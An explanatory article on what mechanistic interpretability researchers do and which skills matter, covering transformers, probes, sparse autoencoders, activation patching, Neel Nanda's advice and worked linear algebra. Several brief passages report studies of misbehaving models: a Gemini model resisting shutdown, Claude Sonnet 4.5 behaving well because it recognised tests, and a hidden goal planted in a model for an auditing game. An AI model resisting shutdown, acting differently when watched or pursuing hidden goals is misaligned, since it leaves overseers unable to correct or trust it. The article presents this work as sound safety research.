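# The skills of mechanistic interpretability researchers

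## What mechanistic interpretability researchers do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network while it runs, change some of them, and observe the effect on the output. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model computes its outputs, and usually nobody knows what procedure the model follows.

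Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models. Some of the researchers involved later moved to the AI company Anthropic, and from December 2021 they published their work on language models in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The field had perhaps a handful of people around 2020 and may have had hundreds by 2025, according to an estimate by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

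Mechanistic interpretability researchers need four skills. They need linear algebra because a network's activations and weights are vectors and matrices. They also need to write exploratory code quickly, form hypotheses from messy evidence, and doubt explanations that look right, especially their own. A project can require all four skills within an hour.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text and returns a score for every possible next piece of text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the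 step at layer $l$ as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

where $h$ is the stream at one token's position, $a$ is what the attention heads add and $f$ is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) adds.

Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current token's stream. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream.

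After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final token by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each token in the vocabulary a number called a logit. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

Researchers study a model's parameters and activations. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes for each input. Anyone with a copy of the model can see all of these numbers, but Nanda told 80,000 Hours that "we just don't know what any of it means."

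### Activations, features and circuits

Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and some sentences later breaks off at "Mr D". The next token is probably "urs", since the tokeniser splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". Rai and colleagues use this example to explain a mechanism that Anthropic's researchers found in small transformers. The example is enough to introduce most of the field's vocabulary.

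The residual stream at the first "urs", a little way into the model, is an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers computed for this position in this text. Among other things, it encodes that the previous token was "D". A feature is an interpretable property that the network represents internally, like this one. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, admits that the notion is fuzzy and explains it mainly by examples, such as "this text is Python code".

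Activations are lists of numbers, and researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. For example, if a feature represents whether the previous token was "D", activations lie far along its direction when it was and hardly at all when it was something else. Nanda finds this hypothesis natural because a transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, and those operations can read a direction with little computation. The hypothesis may not hold for every feature.

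A model may need to represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that researchers often practise on, has 768 numbers in its residual stream at each position and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Features of the form "the token before was X" would alone outnumber the dimensions by more than sixty to one. A space of 768 dimensions has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Only one of these features can be true at a given position, so the small overlaps do little harm. Storing more features than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It makes models harder to interpret, because researchers would like each neuron to represent one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews the evidence that single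 neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things.

The mechanism uses two attention heads. The previous-token head, in an earlier layer, adds to each position a record of the token before it. When the model reaches the second "D", the induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position where the recorded token is "D". That position holds the first "urs", so the head raises the logit for "urs". The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

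### Reading, changing and comparing

Some of the methods researchers apply to activations read them without changing them. To build a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some property and trains a linear classifier to tell them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researcher then has to work out what each direction stands for. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Interpretability* mentions millions of features that its team found in one of the company's production models. A simpler method is to gather the passages on which a neuron or an SAE direction takes its highest values and look for what they have in common. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, which shows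 what the model would predict if it stopped there.

However carefully researchers read activations, they may recover a property that nothing later in the network uses. So they also intervene on the network. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. Rai and colleagues give the example of running a model on "The capital city of France is" and "The capital city of Italy is", then patching one component's activation from one run into the other to see whether the answer shifts between "Paris" and "Rome". Ablation removes a component or a direction. If the model stops predicting "urs" once the previous-token head is removed, the head mattered for that prediction. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the model towards a chosen behaviour.

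The researcher has to choose what to compare after every intervention. Rai and colleagues recommend the logit difference, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", because it cancels out the effect of any component that raises both scores equally.

### Where the field ends

Researchers do not agree on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the field is "about using the internals of a model to understand it". Anthropic sets a narrower aim in its advertisement, to discover "how neural network parameters map to meaningful algorithms". A probe that reliably detects harmful requests fits Nanda's definition but contributes much less to Anthropic's aim, because it does not show what algorithm the weights implement.

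Nanda used to hold something close to Anthropic's view, and his glossary still defines the field as reverse engineering learned weights into algorithms that people can follow. He now thinks that full reverse engineering has not worked out but that partial understanding is useful anyway. His favourite evidence is an "auditing game" in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and set several teams to find it. By his account, most teams succeeded, and a team with an SAE won. This was a single contest among a few teams, which he described secondhand, so it supports little more than the claim that such tools can help.

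In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reports a pivot away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team's scope now includes much work outside the field as usually understood. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda counts working with a model's internals among his team's strengths "even if we're not using this for interpretability at all". By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, would reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about things really present in the network.

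Part of the disagreement over the term "mechanistic interpretability" is social. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify four uses of it: research that establishes causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, research by members of one particular community, and all interpretability research. That community grew out of work on images and AI safety, and turned to language models in 2021. Researchers in natural language processing were already interpreting these models and had held their own workshop since 2018. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newer community often reinvented their methods. They also note that the strictest causal definition, which requires the whole path from input to output, would exclude induction heads.

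A reader of Nanda's guide for beginners, *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025), asked in the comments whether "mechanistic" requires a causal explanation. Nanda answered that he treats the use of a model's internals and rigour as separate axes and cares about both. How the field is defined affects how much mathematics a project needs, but researchers need to check their results under any definition.

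### A week's work

The following project and its figures are invented, but projects like it are common. A researcher has a small open model that summarises customer emails in English. Occasionally it writes a summary in French, although the email was in English.

On Monday she writes a script that runs 400 emails through the model and separates the French summaries from the English ones. The script is ugly and takes an hour, as is usual in exploratory coding. Then she reads each failure. Many mention a price in euros, but some don't, and plenty of emails with euro prices come out fine, so she has only a hunch that the euro sign makes the model treat the text as French. Drawing even a hunch from such untidy cases takes skill in forming hypotheses.

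On Tuesday the researcher uses linear algebra to find a candidate direction for "this text is French". She records activations on ordinary French and English texts and subtracts the English average from the French one. From layer 9 of 24 onwards, the emails with euro prices score noticeably higher along this direction than the other emails. The arithmetic is easier than recognizing that a middling score could come from another feature whose direction overlaps with hers.

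A researcher builds 100 pairs of emails that differ only in the price, "12,50 €" in one and "$12.50" in the other, and patches activations from the euro run into the dollar run. Her first plot is noise because she copied activations into the wrong positions. The two prices split into different numbers of tokens. After she fixes this, patching layers 9 to 12 switches 60 of the 100 summaries from English to French.

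On Thursday, before writing this up, she lists ways in which her explanation could be false. She notices that her pairs differ in the decimal mark as well as the currency, since the euro prices have a decimal comma and the dollar prices a decimal point. She adds euro prices with a point and dollar prices with a comma, and the summaries turn French with the comma, whatever the currency, which rules out the euro sign as the cause. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle of breaking the network into parts, guessing what the parts do, and testing the guess, with a return to the earlier steps when the test fails. Doubting her own explanation is the skill that led her to return to those steps on Thursday.

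By Friday she has a claim worth testing properly. She ablates the French direction in layers 9 to 12, and 52 of the 60 summaries go back to English. Ablating a random direction restores English in 3. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when someone can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, so before she runs the model on 100 new emails, she also writes down which ones she expects to fail. She gets 88 right. Her write-up covers one model and one kind of prompt and leaves eight summaries unexplained. She doesn't know why the model picks French rather than German, since Germans write their prices the same way.

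### How anyone knows which skills matter

Practitioners' guides give the most direct testimony. Their writers succeeded in the field and often recruit for it. Nanda calls *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* "deliberately highly opinionated", and it opens with an invitation to apply to his own mentoring programme. Published mathematics and code are firmer evidence of what a finished result required, but they leave out the dead ends and how much the researcher had to understand. Case histories include some of the dead ends, but researchers write them after they know the answer and seldom write them about failed projects.

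Controlled tests, which check an explanation against a known answer, are the best evidence that researchers need to doubt their explanations. However, the cases with planted answers tend to be simpler than real ones, and the tests measure methods more than people. Job advertisements show only what employers hope for. Anthropic says in its own that not all strong candidates will meet every qualification, so the list is not a minimum. Training programmes can cite what their graduates went on to do, but because they selected those people, it is hard to separate the effects of teaching and selection. Trials of AI agents are the newest source, but they mostly use tasks with answers that a script can check, and their results become outdated with each new generation of models.

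## What experienced researchers tell beginners to learn

Neel Nanda has written much of the advice that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability read. He worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic, and was working independently and producing teaching material for the field when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP (2023). He gives his fullest advice in his beginners' guide of September 2025, where he recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then working in sprints of one to two weeks.

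Nanda admits to an "incredibly biased opinion" of the field, and explains that many of the guide's links lead to his own work because he knows it best. He also selected many of the beginners he has taught. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he invited people to apply to work under him at MATS, a programme that pairs trainees with research mentors. Applicants had to spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem and send him a write-up. About 32 would get a five-week online phase, and about eight of those would go on to twelve weeks in person. People selected this way might learn well under almost any plan, and nobody seems to have compared beginners who followed Nanda's plan with beginners who read for longer first. Others who agree with Nanda haven't always reached their views independently. In *The Field at a Glance* (2026), a newcomer acknowledges drawing heavily on his writing.

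### A month of basics, then projects

Nanda counts a month as about 200 working hours. The basics are linear algebra, PyTorch (a Python library for building neural networks), and at least one library for interpretability experiments. He ranks linear algebra far above any other mathematics. He wants beginners to write a simple transformer from scratch and to be able to code four techniques on a small model such as GPT-2 Small, looking things up as they go: activation patching, linear probes, using an SAE that someone else trained, and finding the passages that activate a neuron most. He also wants them to read one paper closely and skim most of the others, because he often sees people from academia read for months before they write any code.

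One of his exercises is to build a "happiness" steering vector. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 Small on them, and subtracts the average activation on the sad prompts from the average on the happy ones. Adding the difference to the residual stream should make GPT-2's text happier, and another language model can score how happy it is. Two details that a linear algebra course is unlikely to teach can spoil the result. The activation at the first token is often abnormally large, so the learner should leave it out of the averages. The effect also depends heavily on how much she scales the vector, so she should try several multipliers.

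For the short projects, Nanda suggests repeating a published result and extending it, or trying every method on a model with a secret word trained into it. He tells beginners not to agonise over the choice, since they will probably choose badly, and to spend at least an hour afterwards reviewing what went wrong. Once they move on to sprints, he says they should drop their project at the end of each one unless it is going very well.

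Nanda expects people to notice gaps in their knowledge while doing research and to go back and fill them. This works when a gap makes an experiment fail visibly, but some gaps may not. In Nanda's example, a researcher who uses the wrong chat format with an open model may only slightly worsen its answers, and so corrupt her results without noticing. A beginner working alone has no obvious way to discover such an error, which is one reason to take his advice about finding a mentor seriously.

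### Ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a research project into four stages. In ideation the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration she gathers information before she has a definite hypothesis. In understanding she has a hypothesis and tries to convince herself that it is true or false. In distillation she reduces her findings to a few claims with evidence and writes them up. Nanda says this process has worked for him and for others but isn't the definitive way to do research.

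The invented researcher with the French email summaries was exploring on Monday, when she read through the failures and had a hunch about the euro sign. She had moved on to understanding by Thursday, when she listed ways she could be wrong.

Newcomers find exploration the strangest stage because they feel they should have a plan. Nanda says researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on. He judges exploration by how much the researcher learns per hour, and suggests making a new plot every few minutes when experiments are quick. He advises beginners to try another approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and says they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. On longer projects, he allows five hours before changing approach and two days before seriously considering dropping the project.

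Nanda advises beginners in the understanding stage to set a timer for five minutes before testing a hypothesis, list the ways it could be false, and turn them into experiments. Nanda also warns, using Bayes' theorem, that exciting results are more likely than dull ones to be false. Suppose half of a beginner's 200 results are true, and 10% of the true ones look exciting, compared with 40% of the false ones, since a bug can produce almost any pattern. Then 10 true results and 40 false ones look exciting, so four in five exciting results are wrong. The percentages are made up, but exciting results are more likely to be false whenever false results look exciting more often than true ones do.

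Nanda tells beginners to practise exploration and understanding first. He says they can take ideas from existing papers and needn't write up their first projects. He considers writing essential for later projects, partly because researchers often discover while writing that they never ran an experiment their claim depends on.

### Why he ranks skills by feedback

Nanda sorts research skills by the length of their feedback loops, meaning the time between trying something and learning whether it worked. He notes that some skills in the quicker groups have parts that take much longer to learn.

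| Time to feedback | Skills | Related skills that take longer |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing experiment code, running and debugging it, interpreting one experiment | Designing good experiments, catching subtle bugs, spotting interpretability illusions |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results | Noticing one's own confusions, knowing the literature in depth, explaining why the work is interesting |
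| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, deciding when to change direction, recognising a bad idea without doing the project | |
| Months | Having good research ideas | |

Nanda recommends first learning the skills that give quick feedback, since people learn by trying things and seeing what happens. A beginner who runs ten small experiments a day gets 200 chances in four weeks to test whether she can write and interpret an experiment. If each project takes two and a half days, she gets eight chances to judge when to give up on one. In that time she may get no useful evidence about whether her own research ideas are good, so Nanda tells beginners to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

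The ranking gives the order in which to learn the skills, and those at the bottom may be more valuable. When describing what hiring managers look for, Nanda himself says the ability to come up with great ideas and carry them through is rare and very valuable.

A beginner who practises the skills in the top row could produce 200 plausible plots in a month and become more confident without becoming more accurate. A bug in code often produces an error message within seconds, but a wrong explanation can pass the researcher's test, and she then gets no signal until somebody runs an experiment that could refute it. Such an explanation is called an interpretability illusion. In *My Research Process*, a series of posts from 2025, Nanda observes that insufficient scepticism doesn't feel that way from the inside: "It just feels like doing research." He classes spotting these illusions as slow, and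 recommends having a mentor attack the results and looking for flaws in published papers as practice, ideally by rerunning the experiments.

### Research taste

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the intuition and judgement that guide every decision without an obvious right answer, such as judging which anomaly to pursue or which experiment will be inconclusive. People often use the term more narrowly, for the ability to pick a good problem. In a later post in *My Research Process*, Nanda says that talent matters but that researchers largely learn taste. He divides taste into gut feeling, knowledge of the underlying principles, and a sense of which problems in the field are important.

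His exercises, partly inspired by Olah, replace the months-long feedback loop with a shorter one. Before a meeting, a trainee writes down her questions and predicts her mentor's answers. She scores her research ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores, and asks about the large disagreements. She can also practise alone by reading a paper's introduction and predicting the methods and main results before reading on. To generate ideas, she blocks out an hour and writes down at least twenty.

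The exercises with a mentor teach a beginner to predict one person's judgement, and Nanda warns that many mentors have poor taste or taste that suits other fields. Predicting published results has a different bias. Researchers mostly publish projects that worked, so she would see few ideas that seemed promising but failed, the kind she needs to learn to recognise.

Nanda also thinks that novices often form strong convictions about research directions before they can tell which of their ideas are bad. He thinks it helps them to pursue, once or twice, an idea that seems brilliant and find out that it was wrong, and short projects let them do this without losing much time.

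### What changed in Nanda's advice

Nanda has been writing this kind of advice since about 2022. An early list of prerequisites that he wrote with Smith includes many of the same skills: linear algebra, some probability and calculus, Python, and coding and training one's own transformer. They wanted readers to understand that a vector space has no natural set of axes and that a matrix is a map between spaces, and then to start doing research. In another early guide, Nanda told people to spend at least a third of their time writing code and to try to disprove their own hypotheses.

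His advice on which models to study has changed far more. He used to recommend that beginners study models ranging from one layer to two billion parameters, and considered six or seven billion the largest reasonable size. In the 2025 guide he suggests one library for models of up to about nine billion parameters and another for larger ones, some of which people can study on hosted servers.

Neel Nanda no longer recommends toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, although he made his name partly with one. He told 80,000 Hours how inspired he was to find that a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. He now thinks the field has learned the main lesson, that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings would carry over to real models. He also warns newcomers against small refinements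 to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and against projects that only identify a circuit, because researchers who had found one often had nothing further to do with it.

The additions include black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers vary the prompt, read the model's written reasoning, or write the opening words of its answer and let it continue. Nanda's team used to consider methods that examine a model's internals more rigorous, but no longer does. Google DeepMind researchers investigating why a Gemini model resisted being shut down found that reading its reasoning and rewording the prompt was enough.

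The other large addition covers reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The model samples each token in the chain at random, and each one affects everything after it, so an answer depends on thousands of runs of the network. Most interpretability techniques study only one run. Researchers can delete a sentence from the chain, have the model regenerate the rest many times, and compare the answers. Nanda also added long advice on using AI tools, and expected it to become outdated quickly.

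Nanda has changed his mind about what the field is for, but he still advises beginners to learn linear algebra, code a transformer, run experiments early and be suspicious of their own hypotheses. This advice deserves more trust than his current list of topics, which he expects to go out of date.

### Other candidates for the core skill

Nanda says little about formal training. He calls probability and information theory "other bits" and includes statistics as one item in a long list about good science, but he describes causal intervention as a powerful form of rigour. A researcher trained in causal inference could reply that how much an intervention reveals depends on the prediction it tests.

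Suppose she patches an activation from one run into another and the answer changes. She knows that the activation matters, but not what it represents. Causal abstraction is a formal way of testing that. She writes down an algorithm that the network might follow, matches a variable $V$ in the algorithm to a location $L$ in the network, and checks that the two behave alike under intervention. For every pair of inputs $b$ and $s$, she wants

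$$\text{network}(b;\ L \leftarrow L(s)) = \text{algorithm}(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))$$

The left side is the network's answer on $b$ after she replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from its run on $s$. The right side is the algorithm's answer on $b$ when $V$ is set to its value on $s$.

A researcher might think that a network that adds three numbers sums the first two at some location and adds the third later. She runs it on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and patches in that location's activation from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds only the first number, the network should answer 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If she checked only whether patching changed the answer, she would treat 9 and 12 as equal support for her idea.

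Formal training also helps with negative results. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes an earlier part, so the output barely changes. Someone who has studied causal inference knows that a cause can have a backup, and wouldn't conclude that the removed part did nothing. But causal abstraction can only test a hypothesis, not supply one, and the true algorithm in a large language model may be too long to write down. Nanda thinks that models combine some understandable structure with a very long tail of niche heuristics. If he is right, researchers can use formal tests on narrow claims but will seldom get an exact match on broad ones.

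The case for statistics is simpler, and newer projects strengthen it because many of them measure how often a model does something. If a model misbehaves in 8 of 100 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%. Someone who then changes the model and counts 5 in 100 has no good evidence of an improvement. Nanda's advice to report randomly chosen examples and give rival methods a fair trial reflects statistical thinking, but a beginner could benefit from learning more statistics in the first month than he prescribes.

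Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the word "mechanistic" describes how newcomers reinvented methods from natural language processing, which is a reason to rank scholarship higher. Linear probes are good evidence for this view. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" and that they long predate mechanistic interpretability. In the guide he finds it "kind of embarrassing" that a decade-old technique is so useful. Researchers in the older field had also argued for years about whether a successful probe shows that the model uses a property or only that the information is present. A beginner who skims nearly everything could repeat that argument from the start. Nanda accepts that people in the field often redo old work, and suggests literature searches with AI tools. But a search only finds papers on a question the researcher already has, and she may need to know the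 literature to think of the question.

In their review, Sharkey and colleagues start the cycle of reverse engineering by breaking the network into parts, which suggests that choosing those parts well is another core skill. A researcher who chooses bad parts will struggle to describe them, however quickly she codes. Nanda's explanation of why circuit analysis stalled supports this. Researchers used attention heads and layers as their units, and those often had no single meaning. Finding better units takes mathematics and experience of training models, and a month of basics provides little of either. Nanda is one of the review's many co-authors, but he cautions beginners against deferring to it, because opinionated researchers who disagreed with one another each wrote their own parts.

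### The pragmatic and the ambitious researcher

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up on complete reverse engineering and now works towards "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected with future models. The team tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within about two weeks whether a research direction is working.

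Its main example comes from Anthropic. When researchers there ran their usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. They worked out that the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for "this is a test" from the activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The mathematics was elementary, and the hard parts were being suspicious of a perfect score and asking whether the vector itself had caused the bad behaviour, for instance by including some concept of misconduct. The Google researchers don't think the vector did, but they call this an important confounder to check.

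They also describe working without such tasks for much of 2024, when they improved SAEs on technical measures, chiefly how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with few directions. They say they learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would give them an interpretable account of a model. They learned more by trying SAEs on practical tasks, which mostly disproved a prediction that classifiers built on SAEs would handle unfamiliar data better.

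Pragmatic researchers therefore need to choose problems well, run fair comparisons against simple methods, and stop early. How much research taste they need depends on how they work. Lindsey told the Google team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research. His group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before finding a direction that seemed to represent it. The Google researchers attribute his success partly to excellent taste and partly to early access to new models. They recommend that less experienced researchers pick a tentative task, explore for a few days, and then revise the task.

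Olah (2023) still hoped for much more. *Interpretability Dreams* described the research of the time as laying foundations, with superposition as the first obstacle to remove. In December 2025, a few days after the Google team announced its pivot, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares pragmatic work to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to having a proper debugger. A researcher who doesn't know why a safety method works also can't tell when it will stop working.

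Gao proposes demanding tests, such as writing an explanation of when a feature is active, using it to generate artificial activations, replacing the model's real activations with them, and checking whether the model performs as well as before. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter.

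As evidence of progress, Gao contrasts two circuits. A 2022 analysis of how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name to end a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's group explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They checked their circuit by replacing everything outside it with its average over ordinary training text. Averaging over examples of the task would be a weaker check, because it would preserve whatever those examples have in common. Gao concedes that comparing the two circuits isn't quite fair, since the group trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers studied an existing model.

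Someone who wants to do this work needs to train unusual models and design measures of how complete an explanation is, and may also need more mathematics. Gao lists singular learning theory (a geometric theory of how models learn) and computational mechanics (a theory of prediction from physics) among the promising approaches, but Nanda tells beginners generally not to bother with mathematics beyond the basics.

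The two sides disagree most clearly about toy models. The Google researchers say work on toy models, or even on GPT-2 Small, needs an especially convincing justification, because its findings may be quirks of small systems. Gao thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and one person who replied to Gao wants the field to understand one-layer models completely before it moves to two layers. Another replied that full understanding of a large model is out of reach however good the methods become, because no human could hold all its detail in mind.

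The disagreement is partly about time. The Google team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and acknowledges that researchers who are confident they have longer will find its advice less compelling. One critic of the team's post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without a task, but its members disagree about how many.

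Gao and Nanda's team both want researchers to check their explanations with objective tests that could prove them wrong, and to get the results soon enough to change course. A beginner who can't yet judge between the two can start with what they agree on.

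## The linear algebra the work uses

Mechanistic interpretability researchers do most of their mathematics with dot products (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results), vector subtraction, and matrix-vector multiplication. These operations work the same way in three dimensions as in 768, so a newcomer can work through small examples by hand to see what each one does and when its result would mislead her.

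### Projection and ablation

Take an activation $h = (2, 1, 2)$ and a direction $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is

$$h \cdot d = 2 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 2.2$$

This is the projection, the distance the activation extends along $d$. If $d$ were the direction for "this text is French", a linear probe would compare 2.2 with a threshold. To ablate the direction, a researcher subtracts that much of it:

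$$h - (h \cdot d)\,d = (2, 1, 2) - (0, 1.32, 1.76) = (2, -0.32, 0.24)$$

The projection of the result on $d$ is zero. To steer, she adds a multiple of $d$ instead. Adding $5d$ gives $(2, 4, 6)$ and raises the projection to 7.2.

Small mistakes here do not cause error messages. If she forgets to scale the direction to length 1 and uses $(0, 3, 4)$, the same code returns $(2, -32, -42)$, and the model will probably produce nonsense that she could mistake for evidence that the direction matters. Zero may also be an unusual value for the projection. If ordinary texts have an average projection of 1.5, setting this text's projection to 1.5 gives $(2, 0.58, 1.44)$, which removes the information about this text and keeps the activation closer to what later layers normally receive.

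### Changing the basis

The researcher removed one feature, but the ablation changed two coordinates. Choosing different axes makes the operation simpler. With $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, -0.8, 0.6)$ as the new axes, the activation becomes $(2, 2.2, 0.4)$, and ablation only sets the middle number to zero. Converting $(2, 0, 0.4)$ back to the old axes gives $(2, -0.32, 0.24)$ again.

The new axes are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1), so switching to them preserves lengths and angles. Stretching or slanting the axes would change both. Nanda and Smith list this difference as a "bonus" topic, but anyone who rescales activations before comparing their directions needs to understand it.

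Addition and matrix multiplication work equally well in any basis, so Nanda advises looking for a reason before giving particular axes a meaning. A non-linear function can provide that reason because its effect can depend on the axes. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns $(2, -0.32, 0.24)$ into $(2, 0, 0.24)$, but it would leave the same vector unchanged in the new axes, where it is $(2, 0, 0.4)$. The neurons in an MLP therefore form what Nanda calls a privileged basis, and it makes sense to examine them one at a time.

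The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so its individual coordinates should have no special meaning, but in practice some stand out. Anthropic researchers investigated this in 2023 and tentatively attributed it to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### When a cosine is large

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers often use it, for example to check whether two probes have found the same feature.

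The cosine between two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $n$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/n$, and the standard deviation is the square root of that average. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, this is about 0.036, so a cosine of 0.3 is more than eight standard deviations above the average for random vectors.

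This baseline is too lenient because activations do not point in random directions. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. Subtracting their average, $(10, 0)$, changes the cosine to $-1$. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports an extreme case in two layers of the language model XLNet, where a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine between the activations of randomly chosen tokens.

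Subtracting the average doesn't solve the whole problem, since activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured the effect with a steering vector for Qwen3-14B. The vector's cosines with 320 random directions had a standard deviation of 0.014. Its cosines with 320 random directions from the eight-dimensional space where activations varied most had a standard deviation of 0.338, so a cosine of 0.3 there would be unremarkable. For a vector lying entirely inside an eight-dimensional space, the formula predicts $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354, so the steering vector must have lain mostly within those eight dimensions, out of about 5,000.

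The correction to the random-vector baseline is often smaller. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between what neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the residual stream on different tokens. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so a cutoff of $-0.1$ was about three standard deviations from chance instead of six.

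The better baseline is the cosine between vectors made in the same way from unrelated data. For comparing weight matrices, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes first passing random matrices through the spread of the real activations. Even without that step, unrelated random matrices had an average similarity of 0.14 on the paper's measure, so zero would have been the wrong baseline.

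A baseline can also be too strict. Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging the differences between paired prompts, and might test it against vectors built from the same pairs with the sign of each difference flipped at random. If all the differences pointed in exactly the same direction, every flipped vector would have a cosine of 1 or $-1$ with the original. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of their flipped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Failing to beat such a baseline is therefore weak evidence that the original direction is meaningless.

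### Reading a concept and changing it

Suppose a concept raises the first coordinate of an activation by 1 on average and leaves the second alone. The difference between the class means is then $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Both coordinates also vary for unrelated reasons, and they mostly vary together. The covariance matrix records this, with each coordinate's variance on the diagonal and their shared variation off it:

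$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the noise follows a normal distribution, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 69% of the time. The best linear probe is right 87% of the time, and points along

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx (5.26, -4.74)$$

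The second coordinate carries no class difference, but the probe gives it a weight of $-4.74$ because it shows how much noise the first coordinate contains. For example, suppose an activation without the concept has noise $(1, 1)$. Its first coordinate is above the halfway mark of 0.5, so the simple classifier misclassifies it. Its probe score is $5.26 - 4.74 = 0.52$, well below the probe's threshold of 2.63, so the probe classifies it correctly.

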